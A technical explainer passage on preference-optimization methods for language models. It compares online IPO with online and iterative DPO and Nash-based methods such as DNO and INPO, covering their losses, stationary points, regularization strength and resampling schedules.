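People could hardly supply all the preference labels that online IPO needs during training. Guo and colleagues estimate that visibly changing the model's behavior took about 2,000 steps and 256,000 samples, far more than one user could label. Offline IPO can learn directly from human labels.

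Since light shuffling did no harm, a developer can generate pairs slightly ahead of the updates that use them, so the training hardware doesn't have to wait for each new batch. But performance falls if the pairs are too old, and the age at which this happens probably depends on how quickly the policy is changing.

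## How does online IPO differ from online and iterative DPO?

Training methods that use a model's own responses can differ in their loss, how often the model generates new pairs, and whether the reference policy changes during training. The terms "online" and "iterative" describe when the pairs are generated, but they don't specify whether the reference policy changes.

| Method | Loss | New pairs | Reference policy |
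|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | Squared | Every step | Fixed |
| Online DPO | Logistic | Every step | Fixed |
| Iterative DPO | Logistic | Once per round | Fixed, or reset each round |
| INPO | Squared | Once per round | Weighted mix of π_ref and the latest policy |

Online IPO differs from online DPO only in the loss, but it may differ from iterative DPO in all three choices.

### A round of iterative DPO

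In a typical round of iterative DPO, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a large batch. A judge scores them, and the developer pairs high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones and trains the policy on those pairs with the DPO loss. The updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline for direct Nash optimization (DNO), whose practical version is a form of iterative DPO. Each of three rounds used a third of the 63,967 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The model wrote five responses to each prompt and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then scored all six from 0 to 6 in a single query. A response that scored at least 5 counted as a winner and was paired with every response at least two points below it, or at least one point below if the winner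 came from the model and the loser from GPT-4o. Training made one pass through the pairs at τ = 0.1, with some pairs from earlier rounds mixed in. The new model then served as both the sampler and the reference for the next round. The three rounds took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

This way of choosing pairs departs from the theory of online IPO, which requires two independent draws from the policy. It also makes every label deterministic, because the higher-scoring response always wins.

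### What the logistic loss fits

Suppose a share p of people prefers y to y'. Averaged over their labels, the DPO loss on the pair is

−p log σ(τh) − (1 − p) log σ(−τh)

Its slope is −τ[p − σ(τh)], which is zero when σ(τh) = p. On a single pair, then, the two losses have these targets:

IPO: h = (p − 1/2)/τ

DPO: h = log[p/(1 − p)]/τ

With more than two responses, the targets may conflict, and the best fit is a compromise. Write s(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as before. If both responses come independently from μ, the DPO loss is at its minimum when every response y satisfies

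p(y ≻ μ) = Σ_{y'} μ(y') σ(τ[s(y) − s(y')])

The right side is the win rate that a Bradley–Terry model with scores τs would predict for y. DPO therefore fits the scores so that the predicted win rates match the real ones. Chen and colleagues prove that exactly one policy has such scores when μ gives every response nonzero probability.

In IPO's version of this condition, the scores enter linearly, so s(y) is the win rate divided by τ, plus a constant. The logistic function is curved, so under DPO the score of y depends on the scores of all its rivals as well as on its own win rate. The right side still increases with s(y), so a response with a higher win rate always gets a higher score. On the same data, DPO and IPO training therefore favor the responses in the same order, but with different gaps between their scores.

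Replacing μ with the current policy gives the resting point of online DPO,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r_π(y)/τ)

where r_π is the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits preferences among the policy's own responses. Online IPO has the win rate p(y ≻ π) in place of r_π.

### When the game's equilibrium is stationary for online DPO

Calandriello and colleagues ask when the regularized Nash equilibrium π∗ is also a resting point of online DPO. At π∗, τh(y, y') equals the difference between the two responses' win rates. Putting this into the DPO condition gives, for every response y,

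p(y ≻ π∗) = Σ_{y'} π∗(y') σ(p(y ≻ π∗) − p(y' ≻ π∗))

With only two responses, the win rates differ by p − 1/2, and the condition reduces to p = σ(p − 1/2). At p = 0.8, the right side is only 0.57. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so the two sides are equal only at p = 1/2. Calandriello and colleagues prove this and remark that the general condition seems hard to satisfy. They also give an example where it holds, a symmetric cycle of three responses with a uniform π_ref, in which the equilibrium is uniform and every response wins half the time against it.

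The same fact about slopes covers the remaining cases. We subtract the condition for the response with the lowest win rate against π∗ from the condition for the one with the highest. The left side is then the gap between their win rates, and the right side is at most a quarter of that gap, so the gap must be zero. Every response therefore has a win rate of one half, and the formula for the equilibrium gives π∗ = π_ref. So with the same τ in both losses, the game's equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if it equals the reference policy.

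Calandriello and colleagues correctly conclude that online DPO lacks the connection to self-play that online IPO has. But it is easy to read too much into this result, because τ means different things in the two losses.

### The same τ regularizes IPO more strongly

Suppose 80% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, with τ = 1 and a uniform π_ref. IPO sets h to 0.3 and answers y₁ 57% of the time. DPO sets h to log 4, about 1.39, and answers y₁ 80% of the time. To match IPO here, DPO needs a τ about 4.6 times larger. The factor depends on p:

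| Share preferring y₁ | IPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 4 | Factor that makes DPO match IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 53% | 4.1 |
| 80% | 57% | 80% | 59% | 4.6 |
| 95% | 61% | 95% | 68% | 6.5 |
| 99.9% | 62% | 99.9% | 85% | 13.8 |
| 100% | 62% | 100% | 100% | None |

The factor is close to 4 for mild preferences because σ(z) is about 1/2 + z/4 when z is small. This has a useful consequence for games with more responses. If DPO runs at 4τ, the condition for π∗ to be stationary becomes, approximately,

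p(y ≻ π∗) ≈ Σ_{y'} π∗(y') [1/2 + p(y ≻ π∗) − p(y' ≻ π∗)]

The average win rate under π∗ is one half, so the two sides are equal. Online DPO at 4τ therefore has a stationary point near the regularized Nash equilibrium at τ whenever the responses' win rates against that equilibrium are close together, even if preferences between individual responses are strong or cyclic.

In the earlier example with A, B and C, online IPO at τ = 0.1 settles at (0.636, 0.305, 0.059). Solving the DPO condition numerically gives a similar result at τ = 0.4, about (0.65, 0.30, 0.05). At τ = 0.1 it gives (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which puts much more weight on A.

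The two also agree in the limit of weak regularization. As τ approaches zero, any response that the policy still produces with noticeable probability must have a DPO score τs(y) close to zero, and no response can have a score much above zero. The fitted model then predicts that no response wins more than about half the time against the policy. Since DPO matches predicted win rates to real ones, the policy approaches an equilibrium of the game without the penalty, as it does under online IPO. These results describe only the stationary points of training and don't establish whether training reaches them.

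Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) derive the same factor differently in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. They write DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family of losses and expand each around π_ref, where all the smooth ones approximate a squared loss. At the same coefficient, DPO's logistic loss regularizes half as strongly as IPO's squared loss. Their coefficient equals τ for DPO but 2τ for IPO, so at the same τ, DPO regularizes a quarter as strongly as IPO.

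Their experiments, all on fixed summarization data, agree in direction but not closely in size. The squared loss peaked at a coefficient of about 1 and most of the others at about 10, which would put the factor near 20. For DPO, however, they report that a coefficient of about 1 did best over training as a whole, which would put the factor near 2. The more informative result is that the choice of loss made little difference once they varied the coefficient, as the curves of win rate against KL divergence looked similar for every loss and peaked at similar heights.

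### The 2024 sweep over τ

For online training, the best τ that Calandriello and colleagues found was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. This fits well with theory, which predicts a ratio between 4 and 5 for moderate preferences. However, they tested no values between 1 and 5, so a true optimum of 3 or 4 for DPO would probably have shown up as 5 too.

In a plot of performance against τ, online IPO and online DPO behaved very similarly at small τ, but IPO's score fell much faster at larger τ because it regularizes more strongly at the same τ. The similarity at small τ is more surprising, because the two resting points differ there as well. Training probably stops long before it reaches either of them. At the start h = 0, and both losses change the policy in proportion to p − 1/2, so their updates have the same direction. The updates separate only as τh grows. At τ = 0.1 and p = 0.8, the target for h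 is 3 under IPO and 13.9 under DPO, so when h reaches 1, both losses still push it higher.

A developer who switches from one loss to the other and keeps τ the same therefore changes the amount of regularization by a factor of four or more. DPO may then win because it was freer to move away from the reference policy, or lose because it moved too far. Online IPO's 60.8% win rate over online DPO in the summarization experiment avoids this problem because each method used its own best τ. But only five values were tested, so a τ between 1 and 5 might have suited DPO better.

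### DPO's advantage under Bradley–Terry preferences

When preferences do come from a reward r, DPO has a property that IPO lacks. Its best policy is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) for any data policy that covers all responses, because the scores τs = r match every pair exactly and no compromise is needed. Calandriello and colleagues show that this policy is also a resting point of online DPO. (Their theorem names "offline IPO" at one point, but the proof is about DPO.)

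Even when people's preferences are perfectly consistent, IPO's best policy depends on the data. In the earlier example where y₁ beats y₂ at two to one, IPO at τ = 0.1 changes their odds by 5% if nearly all the data consist of a poor third response, and by a factor of 5.3 if the data come from y₁ and y₂. DPO at τ = 0.4 changes them by a factor of 5.7 in both cases. Online sampling therefore changes the goal of IPO, whereas for DPO it changes only how much evidence the pairs provide.

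Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that if DPO's best policy is the same for every data policy, then the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. If almost all the data consists of two responses, DPO must match the preference between those two. If its best policy is the same whichever pair dominates the data, it must match every pair at once, which is possible only if a single set of scores explains all the preferences. When preferences do not follow a Bradley–Terry model, more data from the same source will not remove that source's influence, for DPO or for IPO.

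Like offline IPO, offline DPO has no unique best policy when some responses are missing from the data. Calandriello and colleagues point out that some minima of the DPO loss then give arbitrarily little probability to every response in the dataset. Offline DPO can therefore end at a policy that online DPO would immediately correct.

### Nash methods with a logistic loss

The logistic function by itself doesn't rule out a Nash equilibrium. In the exact version of DNO, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, the loss is logistic, but the target for a pair is

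σ(p(y ≻ π) − p(y' ≻ π))

where π is the policy at the start of the round. Fitting σ of the scaled shift in log-odds to this target makes the shift proportional to the difference in win rates, which is what a mirror descent step requires. DPO misses that step because its labels average to p(y ≻ y') instead. Online IPO's squared loss, as shown earlier, needs only the raw labels.

The practical version of DNO gives this up. Estimating win rates takes many comparisons, so the practical version keeps only pairs with a large difference in score and sets their target to 1, which turns the loss into DPO's. As Tsai and colleagues observe, a difference in win rates can't exceed 1, so the exact target can't exceed σ(1), about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues close the gap between 0.73 and 1 by rescaling the win rates and the penalty together. But a two-point difference on a six-point scale is not a measured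 difference in win rates, and Tsai and colleagues say that they have not tested the approximation.

Their results show that the pipeline works but provide little evidence about the game. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.7% to 45.3% after three rounds. In a separate set of runs, the full procedure scored 43.9%, and removing GPT-4o's responses from the candidates lowered this to 37.0%. Ordinary offline DPO also scored 37.0%, though on different data. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to write like a stronger model. GPT-4o was also the evaluation judge and the opponent, and every result is from a single run.

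GPT-4o gave each response one score, so the preference pairs for a prompt could not form a cycle, and Tsai and colleagues state that they didn't test cyclic preferences. They also don't rank DNO against online DPO. Their online DPO run ended at 29.9%, below the starting model, but they tuned only its learning rate and draw no conclusion from the result.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* presents a newer method for image generators that starts from INPO and replaces its squared loss with a logistic one. The paper's stated reason is that the exact target, a difference in win rates, is hard to compute, but INPO's squared loss already avoids that computation. The replacement also changes the method's fixed point. Once the policy stops changing, the part of the loss that refers to the previous policy vanishes, leaving the condition for online DPO rather than the one for the Nash equilibrium.

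### How often to resample

In semi-online training, the model that writes the responses is synced with the model being trained only every few updates. According to Tsai and colleagues, a 2025 study by Lanchantin and colleagues found that this did about as well as fully online training and much better than offline training. The result agrees with the earlier finding that lightly shuffling an online run does no harm.

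Tsai and colleagues place DNO's rounds in the same category, but the scale is very different. Their first round with Mistral 7B produced 63,978 new pairs, enough for about 2,000 updates of 32 pairs each, all on responses from one fixed policy. Results for a lag of a few updates don't carry over to a lag that long.

In theory, the harm from long rounds depends on the preferences. Under Bradley–Terry preferences with a fixed reference, DPO reaches its final policy in a single exact round, while iterated IPO generally needs several. With cyclic preferences, DPO can overshoot just as iterated IPO does. For the three-response circle with margin a and a fixed, uniform reference, Chen and colleagues find that exact rounds of DPO keep oscillating when τ is below 4a/√3, four times the threshold for IPO. At τ = 0.1, the value Tsai and colleagues used, a circle of 55–45 preferences destabilizes DPO,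 while IPO remains stable up to about 67–33. This is the same factor of four as before, so the two methods are equally stable near the equilibrium once τ is converted.

### Whether to reset the reference

Resetting the reference to the latest model each round is a separate decision from the choice of loss, and it can affect the result more. The changes from each round then accumulate, as described earlier for IPO, and they do so about four times as fast with DPO. In an example with two responses, 60% of people prefer y₁, τ = 1 and the starting policy is uniform. After ten exact rounds of DPO with a reset each round, the policy answers y₁ 98% of the time, compared with 60% if the reference stays fixed.

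The exact version of DNO resets its reference deliberately because it aims to solve the game without a penalty. But its guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, while Tsai and colleagues, like most developers, evaluated single checkpoints. Resetting also makes it hard to compare online IPO with a fixed reference to iterative DPO with a resetting one, because iterative DPO may simply have moved farther from its starting policy.

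### Where the choice of loss should matter

The two losses differ most when preferences are nearly certain. As the table above shows, no single conversion of τ between them works when some pairs are close calls and others are unanimous. A τ that suits the close calls lets DPO move the policy very far on the unanimous ones. Every pair looks unanimous when the judge always picks the same winner for a given pair, or when each pair consists of the best-scored and worst-scored of several responses.

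Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. They treat the shift in log-probability as a hidden reward. In their classification, iterative DPO puts no effective limit on that reward, whereas INPO and a related method, SPPO, keep it bounded with a squared penalty. They worry that an unbounded reward can fit mislabeled pairs arbitrarily closely. Tang and colleagues note, however, that real preferences are almost never deterministic, and that losses like DPO's behave reasonably well when they aren't.

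Online IPO and online DPO may differ less than expected under cyclic preferences, which are the usual argument for a Nash method. When the cycle is strong, every response has a win rate near one half against the equilibrium, and DPO at 4τ comes closest to that equilibrium. The two methods differ more clearly in their theoretical guarantees, since Calandriello and colleagues do not prove that online DPO has a single resting point or a link to self-play.

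The choice between the two losses also depends on the kind of judge. Both can use the probability p that a pairwise preference model returns. But DPO compresses these probabilities into a single score per response, which has no clear meaning when no ranking of the responses fits the preferences. IPO's score is a win rate, which is always well defined. If the judge is instead a reward model whose scores the developer trusts, the argument favors online DPO, because it aims at the policy that maximizes that reward minus the KL penalty, the original goal of RLHF. Online IPO treats reward gaps of 5 and 10 as almost the same, since the better response wins more than 99% of the time in both cases. This protects the policy from a reward model with inflated scores, but it discards information if the scores are right.
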